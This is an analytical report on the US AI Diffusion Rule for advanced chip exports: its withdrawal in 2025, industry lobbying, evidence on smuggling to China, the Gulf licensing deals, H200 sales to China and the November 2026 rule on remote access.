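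These sums cover energy, manufacturing and much else, so they are not a price for chips, and pledges of this size often include investments that would have happened anyway. But the pledges gave the Gulf states something to bargain with that Estonia did not have. Both states announced large AI projects with American companies during Trump's visit to the region in mid-May, after his administration had decided to drop the rule.

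### The favoured countries and China

Tier 1 governments had little reason to protest on behalf of their own companies, which could still buy as many chips as they liked. Taiwan's economics ministry welcomed the island's Tier 1 listing as a sign of American trust.

The ten EU members in Tier 1 could have gained investment from the rule, because a data-centre developer that could not get enough chips for Poland might have built in Germany instead. But their companies would also have had to restrict what they sold to customers in the other 17 members. The Commission complained on behalf of all 27, and it sought a single response partly to keep the Tier 1 members on the side of the rest.

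China's commerce ministry condemned the rule within hours of its release. It accused the Biden administration of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls, and said China would take "necessary measures" to protect its interests. Three days later it said it would look into complaints from Chinese chipmakers that American companies were dumping older chips in China with the help of US subsidies. The ministry did not link that inquiry to the diffusion rule, though the timing suggests pressure. The rule changed little for buyers in China but mattered more to Chinese companies renting or buying chips abroad.

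The US and China clashed more directly in May, when BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. According to The Washington Times (2025), BIS said that using certain Huawei chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. BIS soon softened the wording of its announcement, but China's commerce ministry still warned that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. A data-centre owner in a third country could therefore have faced legal threats from the US for using Huawei chips and from China for refusing to use them.

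### Whether Tier 2 countries turned to other suppliers

Critics of the rule often predicted that it would push Tier 2 countries towards Chinese chips. John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said it risked "ceding strategic markets to our competitors". Oracle, which runs data centres worldwide, argued that the rule would hand Chinese companies most of the global market. Fortune (2025) also quotes an analyst who doubted this prediction, because earlier American controls on chipmaking equipment had made it hard for China to supply the global market.

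The evidence from 2025 supports the analyst, at least for the short term. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. Even if Huawei had exported all of them, they would only have equaled the number that four Tier 2 countries could have bought under their basic caps, and each chip would have been less powerful than an H100. Kessler had an interest in showing that American controls worked, but Chinese companies were still trying hard to buy Nvidia's chips, which suggests that Huawei could not meet their needs.

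The clearest sign of a government turning to Huawei came from Malaysia. On 19 May the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that Malaysia would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend hardware by 2026 as part of a national AI project. Her office withdrew the remarks about a day later, and the trade ministry said that the project was private and that the government had neither developed nor endorsed it. The announcement came six days after BIS had said it would drop the rule, when Malaysian companies could buy Nvidia chips without a licence. The episode shows that Huawei was looking for customers in Southeast Asia and that Malaysia was wary of offending Washington, but not what the caps would have caused.

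The prediction could still have proved right over a longer period. Companies choose suppliers when they plan a data centre, and few projects get from planning to delivery in four months. If the caps had lasted until 2027 while Huawei increased production, a Malaysian company that had run out of Nvidia chips would have had a much stronger reason to try Ascend.

Several governments also talked about making their own chips. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of developing an Indian graphics processor by 2029. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025) suggests that his comments could be seen as a response to American attempts to control the technology. That is possible, but India had approved its national AI programme, including public money for computing power, in March 2024, ten months before the rule. The paper also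 says the government should reconsider its emphasis on buying chips for national use, now that Indian companies can import all they need.

Poland's digital ministry announced a semiconductor project to attract foreign investors and increase the country's technological sovereignty on the same day in February that the press published Standerski's criticism, but Poland had been courting chip companies for years. Intel had planned a large plant there but suspended it in September 2024. The plant would have assembled and tested chips, not designed rivals to Nvidia's.

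Science|Business reported that the chief executive of SiPearl, a French chip designer, hoped the rule would be a wake-up call for Europe. SiPearl's first processor was a general-purpose chip meant to work alongside AI chips in a supercomputer, so a European buyer would still have needed AI chips from Nvidia or a competitor such as AMD, and the rule covered both companies' chips.

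## Why the rule was withdrawn

BIS released the diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump became president, and it took legal effect on release. According to *The Parting Blow*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, companies had until 15 May to comply with the licence requirements, and the public had until the same day to comment. Gina Raimondo, the outgoing commerce secretary, told reporters she expected the next administration might change the rule in response to those comments. The delay in compliance let her successor drop the rule before anyone had to apply for a licence under it.

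### From January to May

On his first day in office, Trump ordered a review of the export control system, with results due by 1 April. Companies lobbied his officials throughout the spring. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published an appeal to the administration in late February. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Washington on 30 April that any new version of the rule had to recognise how much the world had changed.

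Members of Congress also objected to the rule in April. Seven Republican senators wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, on 11 April and made the letter public on 14 April (Freifeld, *US lawmakers urge White House to ditch Biden’s AI chip rule*). They asked him to withdraw the rule and propose an alternative before the May deadline (Wicker, *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). On 30 April, Representative McCormick and colleagues in the House wrote to ask for either withdrawal or "fundamental changes" (McCormick, 2025). Neither group wanted to end chip controls, and the senators described China as "rightly restricted".

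Officials were meanwhile considering several replacements. According to Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs*, one option was to abolish the three tiers and negotiate access with each government separately. Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary in Trump's first term, said that some people were pushing to eliminate the tiers but that the plan was "still a work in progress". Another option was to cut the limit for small orders from 1,700 H100s to 500.

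The second option, lowering the small-order limit to 500 H100s, would have made the rule stricter. A Polish company ordering 1,000 H100s needed no licence before 2025 and could have used the small-order exception under the diffusion rule, but under the lower limit it would have needed a licence. The change also made sense only if BIS kept a worldwide licence requirement, so some officials were apparently still considering amending the rule a few weeks before the deadline.

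On 7 May the Commerce Department confirmed that it would rescind the rule. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. Senator Pete Ricketts (2025), who had led the April letter, welcomed the plan the same day and offered to help write the replacement.

BIS formally announced the withdrawal on 13 May, two days before the public comment period closed. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), gave two main reasons: the new requirements would have stifled innovation and burdened companies, and the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a replacement "in the future" but didn't say when it would come or what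 it would contain.

### Who wanted what

Nearly every company that took a public position had money at stake.

| Speaker | Position on the rule | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Withdraw it | Sells most of the chips that the caps would have limited |
| Oracle | Change it substantially | Rents out computing power abroad, and announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia in 2024 |
| Microsoft | Keep the security standards, drop the numerical caps | Builds data centres in many Tier 2 countries, and invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 |
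| Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) | Withdraw it | Represents chip companies, including Nvidia and AMD |
| Anthropic | Keep it and tighten parts of it | Buys computing power and competes with Chinese AI developers |

The law firm Steptoe (2025) notes that some AI companies publicly supported the rule. Anthropic was the most prominent. It filed its comments on 30 April, the day Huang spoke in Washington. Anthropic doesn't sell chips, so the controls do little harm to its business, and they hold back some of its rivals. Anthropic later hired Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House.

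Microsoft's position is the most informative because the company also stood to gain from the rule. As a large American cloud company, it could have become a universal validated end user and faced less competition from local owners in Tier 2 countries. Smith said in January that Microsoft was confident it could meet the rule's security standards, but he opposed the caps, presumably because the company expected to lose more from slower growth abroad than it would gain from weaker competitors.

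### The case against the rule, and the replies

Critics argued most often that the rule would help China. The senators thought this could happen if Tier 2 buyers turned to what they called China's "unregulated, cheap substitutes" or, according to Senator Roger Wicker, if technology companies in those countries built a complete set of AI hardware and software outside American control. Oracle's Ken Glueck had warned in January that the rule would be among the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry.

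The main reply was that China had few chips to sell. Huawei's limited output in 2025 supports this for the short term. Building an independent set of AI technology would take much longer than the three years the caps covered, and would still require advanced chip factories, which depend on American equipment. If Huawei had begun to export in volume, BIS could have raised the caps in its annual review.

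Smith made a better version of the argument when he told a Senate hearing in May that the rule had sent 120 countries the message that they "couldn’t necessarily count on us", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. A customer choosing a supplier for the next ten years cares about supply beyond this year. BIS's promise to review the caps does not answer this concern well, because a review can lower a cap or leave it unchanged. But Smith's argument applies only to customers who expected to reach a cap, and most Tier 2 countries were far below theirs.

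Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass" of more than 200 pages that officials had written in secret. SIA complained that BIS had rushed out a major policy change days before a new president took office, without meaningful advice from industry. BIS could reply that it had allowed four months for comments before anyone had to comply and that most orders would be small enough to need no licence. That reply works for a university buying 200 chips but is much weaker for a distributor, which would have had to collect certificates from every customer, track each one's annual total and keep up with rules that differed by where a company was headquartered.

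The complaint about process is also partly valid, but it only partly supports withdrawing the rule. If companies had too little say before publication, BIS could have read their comments in May and revised the text. Instead, the administration announced its decision before the comment period ended.

Few people defended the composition of the tiers. Glueck pointed out that Israel and Yemen were both in Tier 2. Deccan Herald's *US Republican senators ask Trump administration to reject Biden's AI chip rule* (2025) reports that the senators also objected to Israel's exclusion from the top tier and to "arbitrary purchase limits". Even Anthropic wanted BIS to let Tier 2 countries with strong safeguards obtain more chips through agreements between governments.

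The senators added that the rule would be hard for companies to follow and even harder for the government to enforce. BIS had very few staff to enforce it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Anthropic proposed more funding for BIS. The caps might have made enforcement easier in one respect, because they would have limited an unusual rise in a small country's imports even if nobody had found a suspicious buyer. But officers would still have needed to visit data centres to check that the chips imported under the cap were still there.

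Nvidia went furthest, claiming that the rule would do nothing for American security. It complained that BIS was controlling technology already available in gaming computers. This was a poor example, because a separate exception let exporters send gaming chips to any country outside Tier 3. Whether the rule would have improved security depends on how many data-centre chips were reaching China illegally and whether those chips made much difference.

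### The evidence on smuggling

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Smugglers mislabel shipments, and a server that disappears from a Malaysian warehouse doesn't show up in Chinese customs data. Researchers therefore have to combine court cases, interviews, trade figures and technical clues, and their estimates have very wide ranges.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a June 2025 CNAS report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, gives the best-known public estimate: smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimate relies on reported cases, other indirect evidence and assumptions about how much smuggling went unnoticed. If all 140,000 chips were H100s, they would equal almost three basic country allocations. The low estimate of 10,000 chips would fill one modest data centre.

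Individual cases show that large smuggling deals happen. In 2024 a businessman told *The New York Times* that he had shipped servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to mainland China, and he showed reporters messages arranging the $103 million delivery. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips. The plea is stronger evidence than an interview, but it doesn't show how many similar schemes went undetected.

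Trade figures are hard to interpret. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips after Washington tightened its controls on China. Part of that growth could be due to smuggling, or to data centres that kept the chips and rented access to them to Chinese customers, which appeared to be legal at the time. Nvidia's accounts can also mislead. Customers in Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of its revenue in the year to January 2025, but Nvidia said that less than 2 per cent of its sales were shipped there, because many companies use Singapore only to handle invoices.

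Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, looked for traces of restricted hardware in software that the Chinese company Tencent had published. They worked by elimination:

- Tencent's code used a communications library that runs only on Nvidia chips.
- It used a number format that Nvidia had supported only since the generation that included the A100.
- It connected chips directly over a network in a way that Nvidia allows only on its data-centre models.

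This narrowed the candidates to a few recent data-centre chips, but the code could not show which one. Tencent said it had trained the model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s, which it could buy legally at the time. Its researchers had used A100s for another model, but those could have come from stocks bought before the 2022 controls. The clearest sign of a breach was a paper on a video-game model that described experiments on eight H100s. Eight H100s fit in one server, so the method can show that a company had access to restricted chips, but not how many it had or whether it bought or rented them.

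Gupta and colleagues concluded that limits on hardware were futile, because Tencent had used better software to get a leading model out of weaker chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a similar argument about DeepSeek in January 2025. He wrote that developers spend the savings from better methods on training still better models, so the company with more chips stays ahead. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the shortage of advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. His remark suggests that the controls were not futile, although it doesn't show that they were worth what they cost American companies.

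In the spring of 2025, Anthropic mentioned in its comments that smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American companies should innovate instead of telling "tall tales". The incidents were real, but they were poor examples of AI chip smuggling. Customs officers in southern China had caught a woman with about 200 ordinary computer processors under a false belly, and officers in Hong Kong had found 70 graphics cards among the lobsters. Smuggled AI servers travel by freight with false paperwork. In June David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made a similar point to Nvidia's, saying that the server racks were eight feet tall and weighed two tons. Two days later Kessler told Congress that smuggling was happening.

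In the same comments, Anthropic made a more useful proposal, asking BIS to lower the 1,700-chip limit for small orders so that smugglers could not keep each purchase just below it. To obtain 140,000 H100s in a year, smugglers would have needed at least 83 front companies under the original limit and 280 under a limit of 500. Officials had reportedly considered a 500-chip limit before Anthropic filed its comments, so the company may have been supporting an idea already under discussion.

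The evidence is good enough to justify licences and inspections in the countries smugglers use, but not caps on honest buyers elsewhere. Officials who believed the CNAS estimate of chip smuggling could still have dropped the caps and kept a licence requirement for Malaysia and Singapore, but BIS withdrew both in May 2025.

### What drove the decision

The administration has not published its internal advice, and officials' public statements were brief. The explanations below are therefore based mostly on the timing of the withdrawal and the administration's actions on related issues.

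Company pressure is the easiest influence to document. Nvidia, Oracle, Microsoft and SIA all campaigned against the rule, and BIS gave the burden on companies as its first reason for withdrawing it. The senators' letter repeated the industry's claims about Chinese substitutes and stalled investment. But some of the public lobbying came too late to have caused the withdrawal. Smith testified to the Senate on 8 May, a day after the Commerce Department had confirmed its plan to withdraw the rule.

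Officials seem to have accepted the industry's case for selling chips to friendly countries but rejected it for China. In April 2025, a month before it dropped the diffusion rule, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on stock and orders. BIS would not have done this if Nvidia could simply get what it wanted. Kharon, a research company that tracks sanctions risks, described the new guidance that BIS issued on 13 May as taking "narrower aim" at China's access.

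BIS's announcement also mentions allied protest. Poland, Switzerland and Israel had raised the matter directly with the new administration. But most of those governments wanted promotion to Tier 1, which Washington could have granted by adding them to a list. The administration had also imposed or threatened tariffs on most of them in April, so it did not generally avoid policies that offended allies. The protests probably made the rule easier to drop by giving officials a diplomatic argument as well as a commercial one, but there is little sign that they were decisive.

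Bargaining over chips with one country at a time fits Trump's approach to trade. Before the withdrawal, Finance News Network's sources described such a plan, and Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* noted that a new policy might become part of the tariff talks. Lawyers at Steptoe reported similar speculation, as did Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Under published tiers and caps, every country knew what it could get without offering anything in return, which would have made it harder for US officials to trade chips for investment or tariff cuts.

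However, the withdrawal gave up most of this leverage. Once BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, Poland, India and Malaysia could buy H100s without an American licence, so the United States had no licences to withhold from them unless it introduced a new requirement. Only countries covered by the 2023 controls, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, still needed licences, so if the aim was to bargain, the withdrawal served it mainly with the Gulf states.

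President Trump arrived in Riyadh on 13 May, the day the withdrawal was announced, and was in Abu Dhabi on 15 May, when the caps would have taken effect. Announcing large data centres there would have been awkward while American companies were starting to comply with a limit of 50,000 chips per country. BIS could still have allowed the projects by approving their owners as validated end users, but the security terms and the restrictions on Chinese investment would have complicated the talks.

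However, the compliance deadline explains the date just as well as the president's trip does. The administration had to act by 15 May regardless of the trip, because exporters would otherwise have had to start applying for licences. The decision was public six days before the president landed. Telling the two causes apart would require evidence of when officials decided to withdraw the rule and whether they discussed the trip, and no such record is public.

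The Trump administration probably withdrew the rule partly because it came from Biden. Kessler said in the announcement that the administration rejected its predecessor's "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies". But it kept Biden's chip controls on China, including the 2023 licence requirement for the Middle East, so this cannot be the only reason.

The evidence best supports the view that industry's objections persuaded officials that the caps were a mistake, and that the deadline forced them to decide before they had agreed on a replacement. Bargaining and the Gulf visit help explain why they were content to postpone the replacement. Public statements do not establish how much each factor mattered to Trump or Lutnick.

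### What the rule's legal status was until November 2026

In May 2025, BIS announced a plan to rescind the diffusion rule and told its staff not to enforce it, but the text stayed in the Export Administration Regulations for another eighteen months. Many accounts say incorrectly that the United States repealed the rule that May. ABC News reported that the Commerce Department "has rescinded" it, and a later statement from a group of senators, which Capitol Releases republished, dates the rescission to 7 May.

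An exporter sending a large order of H100s to Poland on 16 May 2025 therefore formally needed a licence but could in practice ship without one. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that BIS had suspended the requirements companies were to meet from 15 May but had announced no change to the older ones. Exporters still needed licences for China, most of the Middle East and companies anywhere in the world with a Chinese parent.

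A promise not to enforce a regulation is weaker than a repeal, because the same agency can withdraw the promise. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) pointed out that BIS had given no timetable for completing the rescission. Prosecutors and regulators generally have five years to bring an export control case, so a company that did not comply with the rule in 2025 could in theory face a case under the next president. According to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025), a speaker at a June conference imagined a company telling officials years later that a notice on a website had excused it from published regulations, and she called this "a really scary place to be".

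The rule's licence exceptions caused a different problem. Aaron Woolf of SIA said at the same event that some companies had heard they could still use them. This mattered in countries where the older licence requirement applied. For example, a Saudi university needed a licence under the 2023 controls to buy 1,000 H100s, but the diffusion rule's exception for small orders would have let it buy them without one. The university would be better off than before January 2025 if BIS ignored the rule's restrictions but honoured its exceptions. If BIS ignored the whole rule, a supplier that relied on the exception would be breaking the law.

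The most serious confusion concerned the headquarters test, which had applied to Chinese companies outside China since November 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that, when BIS wrote the diffusion rule, it moved the licence requirement for the strongest chips from the section on end users to the section containing the new worldwide licensing system, which it then announced it would not enforce. A seller could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement was still in force. If it was not, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could have bought H100s freely.

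BIS never intended that result, and most lawyers advised clients that the 2023 requirement still applied. But BIS did not issue guidance on this until 2026, about a year after the May 2025 announcement. According to an account on Mondaq, BIS's position was that the requirement "remains fully in force" despite the announcement.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, questioned whether BIS could suspend a regulation by press release. In November 2025 she asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to decide whether the release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can then vote to overturn them. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the GAO found the plan to rescind the regulation was not ready for review, because BIS had not yet taken the steps needed to repeal it.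 The GAO also found that the order not to enforce the regulation was a rule, and that BIS had not submitted it to Congress.

Under the act, a rule is not supposed to take effect until Congress has received it. The GAO's decision therefore cast doubt on the order exporters had been relying on. But the decision had little practical effect, because the GAO cannot force an agency to comply and the act largely keeps such disputes out of court.

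BIS formally removed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, in a regulation that tightened chip controls and mainly addressed Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the regulation the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive. BIS noted in the regulation that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

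According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS deleted the country tiers, the control on model weights and that control's foreign direct product rule, the AIA and small-order exceptions, and the special approval for data centres. It kept the exception for companies that make and develop chips and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the status of several such provisions had been unclear since May 2025.

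The repeal also created a dispute about what the earlier rules had allowed. Many companies had assumed that they could rent chips in third countries to Chinese customers, as long as the work had no link to weapons or military intelligence. BIS now maintained that the 2023 controls already required a licence if an exporter supplied a data centre on behalf of a Chinese company, such as one that used more than half of the centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about earlier data centres "significant but contestable". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS urged companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. Cloud companies that had followed the common reading of the rules in 2025 therefore had to decide whether to report conduct they believed was legal.

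## How chip access has been decided since May 2025

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the diffusion rule, then took eighteen months to issue another general rule on which countries needed licences for AI chips. In the meantime, officials settled the largest cases one at a time, first with the two Gulf states and then over sales to China.

### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed licences since 2023, so Washington could still offer them chip access after it gave up the caps. During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and the UAE agreed a framework for cooperation on AI. The White House said the UAE would bring its security regulations closer to American ones and protect US technology from diversion. The UAE would also invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". The White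 House didn't give a number of chips, but Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement allowed 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies building there.

Licences lagged behind the announcements. Bloomberg reported that BIS issued the first ones under the agreement in the autumn, after the UAE had made firm plans to invest in the United States, and that none were for G42. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi state company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. The department released few details about the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that both companies had to meet.

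Saudi Arabia made a looser bargain. In May, Humain announced that it would buy 18,000 GB300 chips from Nvidia, as a first step towards several hundred thousand over five years. In November, the crown prince visited Washington, where the two governments signed an AI partnership and he raised his investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The pledge covers the whole economy, and the White House did not mention any Saudi promise to match each data centre at home with one in America.

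The table compares these numbers with the 790 million TPP that one Tier 2 country could have licensed over three years under the diffusion rule. The comparison again uses 40,000 TPP per chip, which is probably too low for the GB300.

| Approval or plan | Chips | Approximate TPP | Compared with the old country allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE, September 2025 | 60,400 A100-equivalents | 300 million | 0.4 times |
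| G42, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s | 1,400 million | 1.8 times |
| Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s | 1,400 million | 1.8 times |
| UAE, reported plan for one year | 500,000 | 20,000 million | 25 times |

The comparison makes the first approvals look more generous than they were, because the old allocation applied only to ordinary licences. As a national validated end user, G42 could have held about 1,580 million TPP at the end of 2025, enough for its 35,000 chips at this rating. The reported plan for 500,000 chips a year is much larger, and the American companies' share is 400,000 chips, or about a million H100-equivalents. Under the diffusion rule's 7 per cent limit, those companies would have needed more than 14 million H100-equivalents worldwide to put one year's supply in the UAE.

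Deliveries are harder to trace than approvals because BIS does not publish shipments by country. Microsoft has disclosed the most. In November 2025 it said it had already built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. That is equivalent to about 6,800 H100s, a small fraction of what was promised in the May 2025 announcements.

In July 2026 BIS gave the UAE a standing arrangement through a rule titled *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). The rule moved the UAE out of the country groups for missile and chemical weapons concerns and into A:5, the more trusted partner group. By then, companies in other A:5 countries could buy AI chips without a licence. BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE but exempted its government agencies and a list of named companies. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls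 On The UAE* reports that the list includes two Emirati companies and eight American ones, and that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment.

The two Emirati companies must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their exemption. BIS said it intended to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI. Other companies can ask to join the list, and BIS will judge each request by American security and foreign policy interests and by the applicant's compliance record. BIS expected the change to save only about 50 licence applications a year, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

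BIS justified the promotion partly by the quality of the UAE's trade controls and noted that it keeps an export control officer there. It also cited Emirati investment in the United States and the country's help during Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. The UAE belongs to none of the four international export control groups, whereas Poland and Switzerland belong to all four but were left out of Tier 1 in 2025.

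### Selling the H200 to China

The Trump administration also negotiated over chip sales to China. It began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 but decided that summer to allow sales, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

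BIS turned that announcement into a regulation on 15 January 2026. The regulation allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20, and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit at about 20,900, and Nvidia's GB200 is far over it. The bandwidth limit was needed because TPP doesn't measure memory bandwidth, a gap that had let the H20 through in 2023.

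To qualify, an exporter has to certify that

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order
- making the chips will not take factory capacity away from products for American customers
- its total shipments of that chip to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States
- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users
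- an independent American laboratory will test each shipment in the United States before it leaves.

The application must also list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The laboratory can test a sample it chooses from each batch.

Under the volume limit, Nvidia could apply to sell 500,000 H200s to China if it had shipped a million to American customers. That is ten times the number of H100s that Poland could have licensed over three years under the diffusion rule. However, officials can still refuse any application.

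The payment took the form of a 25 per cent tariff, which Trump imposed on 14 January on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200. Chips bound for American data centres and several other domestic uses were exempt. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, but Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, and the new policy covered only exports "from the United States". Chips sent directly from Taiwan to China still faced a presumption of denial, while those that first went through an American laboratory could get case-by-case review, with the importer paying the duty when they entered the United States.

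BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies buying chips abroad, so a Chinese company could now get H200s more easily for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia. This is odd if the aim was to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, because the location should matter little and American officials could more easily inspect the chips in Malaysia.

Supporters of the sales argued that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei. That is plausible only if Chinese companies would otherwise have bought similar numbers of Huawei chips of similar quality, and Huawei's limited output in 2025 is evidence against this. The sales also depended on the Chinese government. Nvidia said in February 2026 that the US government had approved small quantities for Chinese customers, but that it had not yet earned any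 revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

### A draft that graded buyers by size

The Commerce Department nearly replaced the diffusion rule in early 2026. Bloomberg and Reuters described a draft in March that would have required licences for AI chips almost everywhere, with terms that depended on the size of the cluster:

| Size of cluster | Terms in the draft |
|---|---|
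| Up to about 1,000 GB300s | Simplified review |
| Between about 1,000 and 200,000 | Advance clearance, with conditions such as site visits |
| More than about 200,000, owned by one company in one country | Agreement with the host government, including security promises and investment in American AI |

At 40,000 TPP per chip, 1,000 GB300s come to 40 million TPP, about one and a half times the diffusion rule's limit for small orders, and 200,000 GB300s come to 8 billion TPP, ten times a Tier 2 country's basic allocation. The draft would therefore have allowed far more chips than the caps did before a government had to get involved.

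The draft had advantages over the diffusion rule. Polish and German companies would have faced the same thresholds, which would have answered the European complaint about ranking member states. Cluster size is also closer to BIS's concerns in January 2025 than a country's total number of chips. But the draft would have again required licences for allies that had been buying freely since May 2025, and its demand for investment in the United States would have extended the Emirati bargain to anyone who wanted a very large data centre. Unlike a security condition, such investment does not reduce the risk that a cluster abroad creates.

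The department said that it would not revive the diffusion rule and that officials were discussing how to formalise the approach they had taken in the Middle East. It withdrew the draft from White House review on 13 March. Companies outside the covered countries kept buying chips without licences until the autumn.

### The November 2026 rule

A scandal then prompted a new rule. In early November the press reported on ties between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Megaspeed, a cloud company headquartered in Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed funnelled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections. Huang stepped down on 12 November. BIS released the new rule four days later,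 and it took effect on 19 November.

At about $30,000 a chip, $7.5 billion would buy 250,000 H100s, or fewer if the figure includes whole servers. Under the diffusion rule, Megaspeed could not have bought nearly that many in one country unless BIS had approved it as a validated end user, and the security terms would have required it to account for its chips twice a year. The caps might therefore have caught a case of this size, but an ordinary licence requirement for Singapore and Malaysia would have too, if officials had checked the applicant properly.

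Officials disagreed about the new rule up to its release. The Bureau of Industry and Security took the unusual step of announcing, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had recently accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of resisting tougher restrictions, according to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026). Trump defended Lutnick, saying he had wanted to avoid damaging relations with China. Trump was due at a summit in China the same week.

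The rule removed most of the diffusion rule's text and added two controls, one based on the country a chip goes to and the other on who uses it.

### Licences for five more countries

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the licences because these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters already needed licences for about 40 other countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

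BIS will decide applications for the five countries case by case, weighing how effective each country's export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement (Asianet Newsable, *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*). This is less favorable than the policy for most of the countries already on the list. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes a presumption of approval for destinations in groups D:1 and D:4 and for the UAE, so a Saudi company can expect the default approval that a Singaporean one lacks. It also describes a presumption of denial for most sales to embargoed countries.

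Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States need no licence for the five countries, as long as the exporter sends BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore put any number of chips in Malaysia, whereas the diffusion rule would have limited it to 7 per cent of its worldwide total there. Japanese and German cloud companies are not exempt, although they too could have applied for universal validated status in 2025.

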